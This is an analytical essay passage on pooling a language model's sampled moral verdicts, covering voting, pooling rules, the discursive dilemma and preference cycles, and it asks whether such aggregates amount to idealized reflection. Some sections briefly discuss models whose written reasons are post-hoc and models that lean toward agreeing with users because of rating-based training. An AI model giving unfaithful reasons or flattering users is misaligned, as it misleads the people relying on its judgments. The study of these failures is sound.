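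One reply to the conflict between axioms is that pooled probabilities aren't any single person's beliefs, so they needn't behave like a person's beliefs. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this view to the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek. The reply works well for a committee, and for an operator who only wants to summarize a model's answers. Someone who claims that the aggregate is what the model really believes can't use it, because they are claiming that the probabilities belong to a single believer.

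The operator could instead choose a rule by the kind of error it minimizes. Elkin and Pettigrew show that the linear pool has the smallest total squared distance from the individual probabilities, while the logarithmic pool has the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that penalizes near-certain answers more heavily when they turn out to be far off. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) reports a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that every proper loss function has its own matching pooling rule. A loss function scores forecasts against outcomes, and it is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. A weather service can choose a loss function by considering the harm its mistakes cause. The nurse's question has no observed outcome to score forecasts against, so choosing a loss function is no easier to justify than choosing a pooling rule.

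The case for linear pooling is much simpler when the goal is measurement, because only a weighted mean gives the share of users who would be told "break".

### Weighting answers by reliability

Weighting all answers equally seems wasteful if some are better than others. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate, without an answer key, which models to trust. They used summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. Each model scored how acceptable the narrator's behaviour was, from 0 to 1, under each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and deontology (an ethics of rules and duties).

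The method assumes that each case has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and that each model has one typical score and spread for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. It starts with rough guesses for these values and uses them to estimate the probability that each case is acceptable. It then uses those probabilities to improve the values, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. Models whose scores more clearly separate acceptable from unacceptable cases have more influence on the result.

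The same score can therefore raise or lower the odds that an act is acceptable, depending on which model gave it. Given the fitted values for the first four models, a score of 0.5 from GPT-3.5 multiplies those odds by about 2.7, because that model usually gives low scores. A 0.5 from GPT-4o mini, which scores higher, multiplies them by about 0.6. The program multiplies these factors together. This treats the models' errors as independent once the label is fixed, which is a strong assumption for models trained on much of the same text.

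Yuan and colleagues tested the method by adding a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under a simple mean, the fake model agreed with the consensus more than any real model did, for all five theories. The real models mostly gave scores near the middle, so a random 0 or 1 often determined which side of one half the mean fell on. With reliability weighting, adding the fake model barely changed the real models' agreement with the consensus. This is good evidence that the method can ignore noise. It also suggests that linear pooling, such as a simple mean, can mislead when some answers are extreme and others are near the middle.

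Shared mistakes are harder for the method to handle than random noise. If three of four models make the same mistake, the method will tend to treat it as the consensus and the dissenting model as unreliable. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness, and that a plausible minority view is different from poor performance. But either could produce a low agreement score. For example, Llama 2 13B scored 37.68 out of 100 on deontology, which they took as a reason to adjust the model towards the consensus. Before any adjustment, its score rose to 56.63 when they counted borderline scores of exactly one half as acceptable instead of unacceptable.

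An operator could apply the same method to one model by treating each question template as a separate model and estimating its reliability over many dilemmas. A template like wording 3 would probably lose influence if its answers often differed from the rest. That would be justified if its phrasing distracted the model, but not if it was the only template that drew attention to the patient's trust. The operator can't tell which is true from how well the templates agree. A better reason to reduce a template's weight would be that the model, when given that template, failed a check on whether it understood the facts, similar to the question about Nixon.

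Human judgments are the usual substitute for an answer key. In a sample of 400 cases, Yuan and colleagues found that the consensus matched people's judgments 56.25% of the time on deontology and 60.75% on utilitarianism. Agreement was higher on cases that people considered totally moral or totally immoral, at 67.53% and 77.92% respectively. They acknowledge that what makes one moral consensus better than another is an open question.

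In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues compared two ways of combining five models' answers to 1,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models voted separately and then, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. The researchers measured how much features such as age or the number of people changed the choice, and compared these effects with human preferences. The average difference was 0.209 for the pooled first votes and rose to 0.315 after debate. Todorov and colleagues attribute the increase to models settling on simple rules, such as always saving humans over animals.

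Some of the increase may have come from the debate usually turning a three-to-two split into a single verdict, while pooling the votes preserved the split. A plain majority vote would also have produced a single verdict, without any discussion. Todorov and colleagues decline to claim that the debated verdicts were morally worse, because distance from average human preferences doesn't measure that.

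## Do the combined verdicts form a consistent view, and is it the model's?

The rules so far combine answers to one question at a time. But whether the nurse may break her promise depends on other questions, such as whether the promise still binds her and whether keeping it would do harm. An operator can combine the model's answers to those questions too, and the combined answers may contradict one another. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on group judgment, treats coherence and accuracy as separate demands, and argues that hardly anyone would call an expert panel wise if its judgments didn't fit together. Anyone who claims that the combined verdicts are the model's view likewise has to show that they are coherent.

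### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose every chain uses the same rule: the nurse should keep the promise if and only if it still binds her (P) and keeping it does no serious harm (Q). The chains differ only on whether P and Q hold.

| Share of chains | Promise still binds (P) | No serious harm (Q) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| One third | Yes | No | Break |
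| One third | No | Yes | Break |
| Majority | Yes (2/3) | Yes (2/3) | Break (2/3) |

Each chain is consistent, but the majority answers aren't. In the majority answers, both conditions for keeping the promise are met, but the verdict is to break it. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) describes the case of *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to review a trial if a confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. Three of the nine justices split in the same pattern as the table.

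A self-consistency vote counts only the last column, so it returns "break" and does not show the conflict. Half of the chains behind "break" rely on serious harm, and the other half on the promise no longer binding. This matters if the nurse asks why she may break her promise, because two thirds of all the chains contradict whichever reason the operator gives her.

Sampling more chains may not remove this conflict. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, the highest and lowest possible chances of such a conflict each follow one of four patterns as the number of votes grows: the chance is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes, or stays above a fixed positive level. The pattern depends on the distribution that the votes come from. If the true shares are one third each,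 the conflict appears in 22% of samples of three chains, 63% of samples of 11, and over 99% of samples of 101. If 60% of chains accepted both conditions, the chance of conflict would shrink toward zero as the sample grew.

The shares are consistent, since P and Q can each have a probability of 2/3 while their conjunction has a probability of 1/3. The contradiction arises only when the operator rounds each share to yes or no, so someone who wants to measure the model's replies can just report the shares.

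### The theorem of List and Pettit

Other voting rules run into the same trouble. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, considered at least two judges who answer a set of questions that includes P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". Each judge's answers are complete (the judge accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the judge accepts whatever follows from the other answers). They then placed three conditions on the rule that combines the answers:

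- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of such judges.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the judges trade places.
- Systematicity: the collective answer on a proposition depends only on the judges' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem states that no rule can meet all three conditions and always return answers that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

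The nurse's table shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of chains accepting a proposition can matter. Two thirds of the chains accept each of P, Q and "break", so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "keep", which implies P and so contradicts the rejection of P. List and Pettit's proof builds a similar case for any number of judges.

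An operator therefore has to give up at least one requirement. Anonymity is hard to give up because the chains are random draws from one prompt, so there is no reason to weight one more than another. Returning a single chain whole would guarantee a consistent answer but bring back the randomness that voting was meant to remove.

The operator can give up universal domain without harm if the chains happen to line up. Suppose every chain that concludes there is no serious harm also concludes that the promise is binding. The operator can then arrange the chains in a row, starting with those that reach both conclusions, then those that conclude only that the promise is binding, then those that reach neither. With an odd number of chains, the majority answers match those of the middle chain. But the operator can't count on the model to write chains that line up.

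Giving up completeness means leaving some questions open. List and Pettit report that with three questions, accepting only what more than two thirds of the judges accept always avoids contradiction. If more than two thirds accepted each of P, Q and "break", at least one judge would have to accept all three, and no consistent judge does. In the nurse's case, exactly two thirds of the judges accept each one, so the operator gets no answer to any of the three questions.

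More elaborate methods do no better on this example. The method in Camps, Mora and Saumell's *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (2010) raises the support for each proposition to at least the support for the weakest premise in any argument for it. P and Q each have support of 2/3, so support for "keep" rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the same as for "break". Likewise, "break" and P raise support for the denial of Q to 2/3, and "break" and Q do the same for the denial of P. Every proposition then has the same support as its negation, so the method leaves all three undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes distance-based procedures. One such procedure picks the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the chains, but the three positions in the table tie on that count.

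These methods fail because the chains are evenly balanced. "Undecided" may be the most accurate result to report, but the nurse still has to act.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to give up systematicity and treat some propositions as premises. In premise-based voting, the operator takes separate votes on P and Q and draws the conclusion from the results. In the nurse's case, this gives "keep". Conclusion-based voting, which self-consistency uses, gives "break".

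Let x be the share of chains that accept both conditions, y the share that accept only P, and z the share that accept only Q. As Camps and colleagues set out for a jury, conclusion-based voting returns "keep" when x > 1/2, and premise-based voting returns it when both x + y > 1/2 and x + z > 1/2. Premise-based voting therefore returns "keep" whenever conclusion-based voting does, and in some other cases too. Under this rule for promises, switching from conclusion-based to premise-based voting can only change a verdict from "break" to "keep". If the rule instead listed two conditions that must both hold before the nurse may break her promise, the same switch could only change a verdict from "keep" to "break".

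One argument for premise-based voting is that it can be more accurate. Suppose both conditions hold, and each chain is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently of the other. A chain then gets both right only 49% of the time, so a conclusion-based vote over 11 chains returns the right verdict about 47% of the time. A premise-based vote over the same chains gets both conditions right about 85% of the time. Adding chains lowers the first figure and raises the second. This depends on the chains being right about each condition more often than not, which is as hard to establish on a disputed moral question as it was for the verdict.

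Someone also has to decide what counts as a premise, and List and Pettit find no independent way to tell. Two people can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake in logic. One is confident about P and Q and infers that the nurse should keep her promise. The other is more confident that she should break it than about either P or Q, and infers that P or Q must be false.

The premise-based result also depends on how finely the operator divides the premises. Suppose the promise is binding according to every chain, but keeping it would seriously harm only the family according to a third of them, only the patient according to another third, and no one according to the rest. If the operator asks whether keeping the promise would seriously harm anyone, two thirds of the answers are yes and the result is "break". If the operator asks about the family and the patient separately, two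 thirds of the answers to each question are no and the result is "keep".

With three premises, a premise-based vote can even produce a result that every voter opposes. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They think it worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so the premise-based vote comes out in favor of it. In the same way, an operator who combined the chains premise by premise could tell the nurse to keep her promise when every chain ended with the verdict that she should break it.

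The operator cannot always avoid the problem by keeping the questions simple. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) proves that majority voting always gives consistent verdicts exactly when the logical rules linking the questions can be written as statements about at most two propositions each. "If the nurse should keep the promise, it still binds her" meets this condition. Two majorities always overlap, so if most chains accepted that she should keep the promise and most denied that it still binds her, at least one chain would have broken the rule itself. "If the promise binds and there is no serious harm, she should keep it" links three propositions. Three majorities need not have any chain in common, so the combined verdicts can break this rule even when no single chain does. Any verdict that depends on weighing two considerations is likely to involve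 a rule of this kind.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

One reply is that none of this matters, because a model's written reasons may not have produced its verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the answer is fixed before the model writes its chain of thought. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that the language of universal moral principles in models' explanations may be a surface style produced by training rather than a sign of underlying beliefs. If so, premise-based voting would count votes on reasons that did not produce the verdicts, and the self-consistency vote would lose nothing by ignoring them.

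The evidence from moral questions is less extreme. *MoReBench* (2025) took 30 cases for which human experts had written reasoning in favour of each of the two possible actions. The researchers let each model choose using its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for the same action, and then with an expert's argument for the other action. The argument for the same action served as a control, since a model might change its choice simply because a person wrote the text. The content of the reasoning could materially change the final choice, and the researchers call written moral reasoning "moderately faithful". This shows that a model can respond to reasons it is given, but it is weaker evidence that the reasons a model writes unprompted are the ones that led to its choice.

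Giving the same answer with and without a chain of thought is a common sign of post-hoc reasoning, but it is a poor test of whether the chain reflects the real basis of the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that unchanged answers occur mostly on questions where the model already leans strongly one way, whereas chains that misrepresent the basis of the answer are more common where the leaning is weak. If this pattern holds for moral questions, the written reasons are least trustworthy on dilemmas where the model is nearly split, which is also where voting matters most.

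The reply also weakens the case for voting, because if the chains of thought don't shape the answers, there are no separate lines of reasoning whose mistakes could cancel out.

An operator who thinks the text does carry information can try to use it. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) proposes converting each chain into a list of numbers that represents its content, then using the distances between chains as well as their final answers. This keeps some of the information that a vote discards, but chains with similar wording can rest on different premises. For example, a chain in which the promise binds and one in which it doesn't may use nearly the same words.

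### How averaging breaks rankings and makes them

Combined verdicts can also be inconsistent when a question has several options. Take three from the nurse's case: keep the promise (x), break it after telling the patient (y), and break it without telling the patient (z). Suppose a third of the chains rank them xyz, from best to worst. Another third rank them yzx, on the grounds that the family must be told and that honesty with the patient comes next. The rest rank them zxy, on the grounds that telling the patient would be the cruellest course.

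Two thirds of the chains then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Every chain has a ranking, but the majorities form a cycle, as Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. An operator who compares two options and then sets the winner against the third can make any option win by comparing it last. For example, z wins if x and y are compared first, because x beats y and then loses to z. Grandi's result covers this case too, because "if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z" links three propositions.

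Averaging two answers can produce a cycle even when each answer fits a ranking, as Wasson and colleagues show with an example in their study of how models rank moral values. One set of probabilities is 0.9 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.9 for x over z, which fits the ranking xyz. Another set, for the same pairs, is 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits yzx. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

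Averaging can also make inconsistent preferences look consistent. Suppose that under one wording a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each with probability 0.9, and that under another wording all three probabilities are 0.1. The preferences form a cycle under each wording, but in opposite directions. The averages are all 0.5, the same as for a model that follows the ranking xyz half the time and zyx the other half, even though this model had no consistent ranking under either wording.

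Any ranking of three options makes either one or two of the statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x" true. If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the probabilities of the three statements must add up to between 1 and 2. The two wordings give sums of 2.7 and 0.3, which are both outside this range, but their average of 1.5 is inside it.

### Five models and seven moral principles

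Wasson and colleagues tested whether real models' choices have this kind of order. They took seven principles from a theory in moral psychology: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they used one-sentence stories in which somebody violates it, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of his compatriots (loyalty). They gave the model two stories and asked it for the number of the morally worse one.

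Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote out all 21 for each of six blocks of stories, from the most severe violations to the mildest, and presented each pair in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each of five models, or 60 sets in all.

They applied two main tests to each set. A set fits a single ranking if some ordering of the seven principles gives the higher-ranked violation at least half the probability in every pair. It fits a mixture if the probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random each time. A set can pass either test without passing the other. The nurse's cycle of two-thirds majorities fits a mixture but no single ranking. A set in which x always beats y and y always beats z, but x beats z only half the time, fits a single ranking but no mixture.

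| Model | Sets fitting a single ranking (of 12) | Sets fitting a mixture (of 12) | Average of all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 5 | Fits both |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 5 | Fits both |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 3 | Fits both |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | Fits both |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 0 | Fits neither |

Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking and 13 fitted a mixture. Only 8 fitted a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, most of them from GPT-5.2. The total of 36 is still far above chance, since a model that chose at random in each pair would produce a ranking about once in 400 tries. But a ranking need not reflect any moral view. If the stories in each pair appeared in the order of one fixed list of principles, a model that always chose the first story would produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the stories would reverse it.

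Something close to this seems to have happened. In 26 of the 30 blocks (six for each model), reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking or the violations of it. In the 14 blocks where both orders gave a ranking, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek never changed their preference on more than three of the 21 pairs, while Llama, Gemini and Grok reversed between 17 and 20. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from the worst moral violation to the second least bad.

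Averaging hid all of this. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests, and all four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Most human participants in an earlier study had put the same two principles at the top and bottom. Someone who saw only the averages could conclude that these models share a stable moral hierarchy much like people's. Wasson and colleagues call the hierarchy an "aggregation artifact".

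They add that, for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the model's averaged ranking matches none of the rankings from its separate sets. Their detailed results support this for DeepSeek and Grok, though for each model one separate ranking differs from the average only in the order of two neighbouring items. The claim is wrong for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block in both orders.

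### What the artifact does and doesn't undermine

The study averaged over both the order of the stories and the stories themselves. Averaging over order is justified, and it cancels preferences for a number as well as a position because the numbers stayed in place while the stories swapped. The ranking in Gemini's average may therefore reflect a weak preference that position effects had hidden, but it may also come from mixing different stories. An average over the two orders within each block would help separate these explanations, but Wasson and colleagues report only the average over all 12 sets.

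Averaging over stories is harder to defend as a way to find one ranking. In the first block's liberty violation, a man stops his wife from leaving home, while in the last block's, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot. A sensible judge could rank these differently against the other violations. Human raters also rated the physical-care story about one point worse than the loyalty story on a five-point scale in every block, so the models' agreement on the top and bottom places may reflect how bad the particular stories were.

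The mixture test is also easier to pass after averaging. Averaging can turn sets of probabilities that fail into one that passes, but if every set passes, the average must pass too. With three options, any probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 pass. Before averaging, a set can fail even when the model strongly prefers one option in every pair. GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both orders of the fourth block, with at least 90% on every pair, yet one of those two sets failed.

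Because the researchers read each choice from first-token probabilities, they switched reasoning off in all five models and left out Claude, which doesn't provide those probabilities. They acknowledge that reasoning might make the choices more orderly. The results therefore cover only quick choices and can't show whether a vote over long reasoning chains would be more consistent.

### Whose view it is

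Porello's distinction between aggregate and corporate attitudes helps us judge whether the combined view is the model's. An observer assigns an aggregate attitude to a group by counting its members' attitudes, while a corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. An agent can't hold openly inconsistent beliefs at the same time, so a group whose majority answers contradict each other can't hold those answers as an agent.

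Porello proposes changing the logic so that majority answers no longer conflict. The new logic distinguishes a looser sense of "P and Q", in which one group of voters accepts P and a possibly different group accepts Q, from a stricter sense, in which a single group accepts both. In the nurse's case, the chains support "P and Q" by majority only in the looser sense, so "keep" doesn't follow. This describes the chains accurately and consistently, but it doesn't supply a position that anyone could act on or argue for, and no single chain combines P, Q and "break".

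Unlike a committee's votes, a language model's chains all come from the same weights, so the model could have a stable view, and experiments can test whether it does. Huang's results suggest that it sometimes does, since ratings, free text and balanced yes-or-no questions elicited similar stances across his dilemmas. This is compatible with the transitivity study by Wasson and colleagues. Huang tested whether a model's stance on one story stays the same when the question format changes, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether its choices about many stories fit one ranking of values. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, just as a person can have firm opinions about particular cases but no general theory.

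An aggregate is most plausibly the model's view when it resembles the model's separate rankings. GPT-5.2's average comes fairly close. All ten of its separate rankings put physical care among the two worst violations, and nine put loyalty as the least bad, as in the average. Gemini's average also puts physical care as the worst, but its separate rankings do so only when the stories appear in the original order. In two of the three rankings from the reversed order, physical care is the least bad. The average may still reflect a slight preference, but an operator who used it to predict Gemini's answer to one question in one order would often be wrong.

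A consistent view can belong to the model and still be a poor one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* measures consistency by reversing the order of the options. It measures validity separately, by checking whether a model sides too readily with the person telling the story, accepts a misleading premise, or misses the moral of a fable. According to its subtitle, training models on moral arguments, with the models assigning their own rewards, makes them "decisive but pliable". Such a model could give the nurse the same verdict whatever the order of the options, and still change it if she described the promise in a way that favoured the answer she wanted.

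## Could the combined verdict stand in for idealized reflection?

A combined verdict can be consistent and the model's own even if the model hasn't thought the question through. Idealized reflection is a more demanding standard. Philosophers have described it in several ways, and we can check a combined verdict against each one.

### What idealization demands

One account analyses moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react. Roderick Firth defended it in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), which Kawall calls perhaps the best-known explicit defence of such a theory. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, reacts consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. On this view, the nurse acts wrongly if such an observer would disapprove of what she does.

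In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe requires an ideal observer theory to describe circumstances that guarantee the judge's responses have authority in setting the moral standard. People outside those circumstances lack that authority. Anyone who replaces the observer with a combined verdict therefore has to explain why averaging gives an answer that authority.

Rawls started from real judgments. In a 1951 article, he listed the features of a considered judgment. The judge has carefully examined the facts, has heard the people concerned, doesn't stand to gain from the answer and feels certain of it. The judgment is also stable, meaning there is evidence that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, which remain open to revision.

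Michael Smith's account relies on agreement. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he restates the view from his 1994 book that something is desirable in itself if everyone whose beliefs and desires could survive reasoned criticism would want it for its own sake. "Everyone" includes all possible reasoners as well as actual ones. If all actual people wanted only pleasure, their agreement could still be an accident, since other possible people might agree on something else.

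*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies idealization to AI. It proposes that a future superintelligent system first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", then act where those wishes converge. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred can reasonably be said to want box B.

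For Yudkowsky, convergence depended on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people shared them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. While revising the paper, he made these rules optional, partly because they could make the programmers' starting point too hard to replace.

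### Whose reflection?

Idealized reflection on the nurse's question could be the model's, the nurse's or humanity's. Samples from one model are direct evidence only of how that model answers now. An operator can partly test how it would answer on reflection by giving it missing facts, the best opposing argument and a chance to revise, then checking whether the earlier aggregate predicted the later verdict. *MoReBench* did something similar by replacing a model's reasoning with an expert's argument for the other action, which could change the model's choice. If one good argument overturns an aggregate, the aggregate was a poor predictor of what the model would conclude after hearing it.

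The nurse's own reflection would start from her values, and she may give loyalty to patients more weight than the model's answers do. An operator could describe her values in the prompt, but the samples would still show only the model's guess about her, and averaging would only make that guess less noisy. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and he treats the friend's disagreement as final if the friend has already heard the argument. By the same standard, if the nurse reads the model's case for breaking the promise and rejects it, a large majority of chains in favor of breaking it is no evidence that she would agree on reflection.

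In the kidney cases in Hosseini and colleagues' study, the models usually chose to decide randomly, while most people in the earlier study chose a patient. This counts against the claim about humanity, which is based on the fact that models learn from human writing, so sampling them might be an easy way to poll people.

Kazeev and Phan argue in *Position* (2026) that even an accurate poll might miss what people would want on reflection. People say they value honesty in AI systems, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate replies. Collecting more ratings measures that tendency more precisely but doesn't correct it. Kazeev and Phan would instead hold AI systems to a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they think reflects what people aspire to.

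Their point also applies to the model's own samples. Developers train models on such ratings, so every chain may lean towards agreeing with the user. If the nurse's message hints that she wants to tell the family, sampling a hundred more replies to it won't remove the hint.

### Comparing demand by demand

The table lists what the accounts ask of a judge or a judgment, and what voting and averaging contribute.

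| Demand | What combining answers supplies |
|---|---|
| The verdict doesn't depend on chance | Yes, within a cell, given enough chains |
| It doesn't depend on the order of the options | Yes, if the operator averages over orders |
| It doesn't depend on irrelevant wording | Only after someone decides which wording is irrelevant |
| The judge knows the relevant facts | No |
| The judge has no stake or slant | No, if the slant is in every prompt or in the model's training |
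| The judge revises principles and judgments together | No |
| Other competent judges would agree | No, because the samples come from one model |

The combined verdict falls short of idealized reflection most clearly because it adds no new information. Suppose the family already knows what the patient wanted to keep secret. Telling them would then spare them no distress, so the main reason for breaking the promise disappears. If the prompt leaves this out, the chains can only guess at it. The nurse is in Fred's position because she wants to spare the family distress and has picked the wrong way to do it. A model that could ask her questions might discover the mistake, but it would learn this from her answer, not from the averaging.

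Some common procedures discard signs that the model needs more information. A judge who doesn't know what the family knows should ask before deciding. If 30% of the chains end by asking what the family knows, a parser that looks for "break" or "keep" drops them as unreadable, and the vote counts only the chains that didn't ask. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found only three that tested whether a model can tell when it needs to know more.

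Combining answers also leaves out revision. Suppose the combined verdict is that the nurse may break her promise, while another combined verdict is that a lawyer must keep a similar promise to a dying client. A person seeking reflective equilibrium would look for a relevant difference between the cases, and give up one of the judgments if there wasn't one. An operator who combines the answers to each question separately never makes that comparison. The operator could show the model both verdicts and ask it to reconcile them, but that reflection would be a separate step from the averaging.

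Yudkowsky describes three difficulties in extrapolating a person's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now. A split among chains is a little like spread. GPT-5.6-Luna must sometimes have said both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it, which is a little like muddle. Sampling can therefore help an operator measure the first two difficulties, but it doesn't address distance, because every chain records what the model would say today rather than after idealized reflection.

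Agreement among chains also falls short of the agreement Smith required. He rejected agreement among all actual people as too accidental, and a hundred chains from one model are a much narrower group. If the developer had trained the model slightly differently, the hundred chains might have agreed on the other verdict.

### Stability as a mark of a considered judgment

A defender of the aggregate can point out that it meets two important demands of reflection by removing the effects of chance and of the order of the options. A judgment that changes when someone reads out the options in a different order isn't a considered one, because the judge isn't responding to reasons, at least at that moment. For a model, checking that these effects have been removed is easy and takes little compute.

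This argument is stronger if the aggregate is an input to reflection instead of a replacement for it. Reflective equilibrium has to start from some judgments, and Rawls wanted to filter out the ones people make hastily, under stress or with something to gain. An operator helping a model revise its principles would do better to start from averaged verdicts than from single replies, which may be flukes.

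The aggregate has a weaker claim to replace idealized reflection because its stability comes from averaging. Averaging over option orders produces a stable result even from a program that always picks the first option. Stability is evidence of considered judgment when the model shows it before the averaging. Under wording 3, the model favours "keep" in both orders, which is some evidence that it is responding to the question. Under wording 1, the model changes its verdict when the options swap places, and averaging the two answers to 0.60 doesn't make its judgment any less dependent on their order.

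Rawls's notion of stability was also broader, because it concerned different competent judges deciding similar cases, while repeated sampling gives one model's answers to the same case. Comparing several models on several promises would come closer to Rawls's notion, although models trained on much of the same text are less independent than judges from other times and places.

### Counting conclusions and weighing reasons

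The main objection to treating the vote as reflection is that the vote only counts conclusions, without weighing the reasons for them as reflection would. Suppose the prompt about the nurse includes a long description of the family, with one sentence saying that they have asked the staff not to pass on anything the patient said. This request is a strong reason to keep the promise. Suppose also that the model treats it as decisive in every chain that mentions it, but only 10% of the chains do, and the other 90% end in "break".

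Sampling more chains raises the chance that the decisive reason appears somewhere in the text but lowers the chance that it affects the verdict. With 11 chains, there is about a 69% chance (1 − 0.9¹¹) that at least one takes the sentence into account, but only about a 0.03% chance that six or more do, as a majority for "keep" would require. With 40 chains, the chance that at least one does rises to about 98.5%, and a majority for "keep" is even less likely.

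The count in this example measures how easily the model detects a fact, not how much the fact matters. Someone thinking the question over would need to notice the family's request only once. People also usually reject a past opinion because they had the facts wrong or had contradicted themselves, not because they held it on a minority of days.

A defender could reply that strong reasons tend to be noticeable, so how often a reason appears is a rough guide to its strength. This is plausible for familiar considerations, such as the harm of breaking a promise, which appear throughout the text that models learn from. It is less plausible for details specific to one case, which often make a moral question hard. A better reply is that counting answers protects against persuasive mistakes. If one reasoning chain in 11 contains an elegant argument based on an invented fact about hospital policy,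 the other ten can outvote it, whereas someone reading the chains for good reasons might be persuaded by it.

Confidence weights don't solve the problem. Logarithmic pooling gives near-certain answers more influence, and Yudkowsky's original rules gave more influence to strong, clear preferences. But a model can be nearly certain for a bad reason, and someone or something has to read the reasons to weigh them.

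### One verdict written from many chains

The operator can have the model itself read the sampled chains by putting them all in a new prompt and asking for one considered verdict. In the example, the prompt would include the family's request if at least one chain mentioned it, which would nearly always happen with 40 chains. The model could also detect that two chains assume different facts, or that an argument repeated in many chains has a gap. A written verdict can come with a single set of reasons, which avoids the discursive dilemma's mismatch between majority premises and majority conclusion.

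Universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an early and more limited method of this type. The model reads its sampled replies and selects the most consistent one. This extends voting to free-form text, such as summaries, where a program can't match identical answers. But selecting by consensus is still a loose form of counting. To get the model to weigh reasons, the operator has to ask for something else, such as the best-supported verdict.

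That instruction is a free parameter, and probably an important one. Choi and colleagues found that the instruction affected how often models chose a compromise or reframed option. A request to "reconcile" 11 chains might well push the model towards compromise, while a request to "find the strongest argument" might lead it to favour whichever chain is most forceful.

The order of the texts also becomes a problem again. Eleven chains can appear in 39,916,800 orders, so averaging over all of them is impractical. A cyclic set needs only 11 orders, though each requires a long call. The operator must also decide whether to include each chain's verdict. A model given eight chains for "break" and three for "keep" may side with the majority. Removing the verdicts from the text helps only if the arguments don't make them obvious.

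The model that reads the chains has its own biases. Kazeev and Phan point out that non-expert raters use fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality, and that training on their ratings rewards the appearance of competence. A model trained this way may prefer the most polished chain. If it has the same weights as the model that wrote the chains, it may also make the same errors and so accept them. A different model could catch some of these errors, but its own moral leanings would then influence the verdict, which would no longer reflect only the first model's views.

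The written verdict is also only one random draw. If the operator runs the final step ten times and gets seven verdicts for "break" and three for "keep", the obvious remedy is to take a vote, but that counts conclusions again. The model could instead read the ten verdicts and write an eleventh, but that verdict would also be one random draw.

Synthesis still comes closer to reflection than voting does, because it can use information that voting discards. But it may not weigh reasons, and an operator could check this with two simple edits to the prompt. The first is to paste in four extra copies of a weak chain, which adds votes but no reasons, so a model that weighs reasons should keep its verdict. The operator could also delete the one sentence that mentions the family's request. This removes a reason but almost no text, so a verdict that depended on that reason should change.

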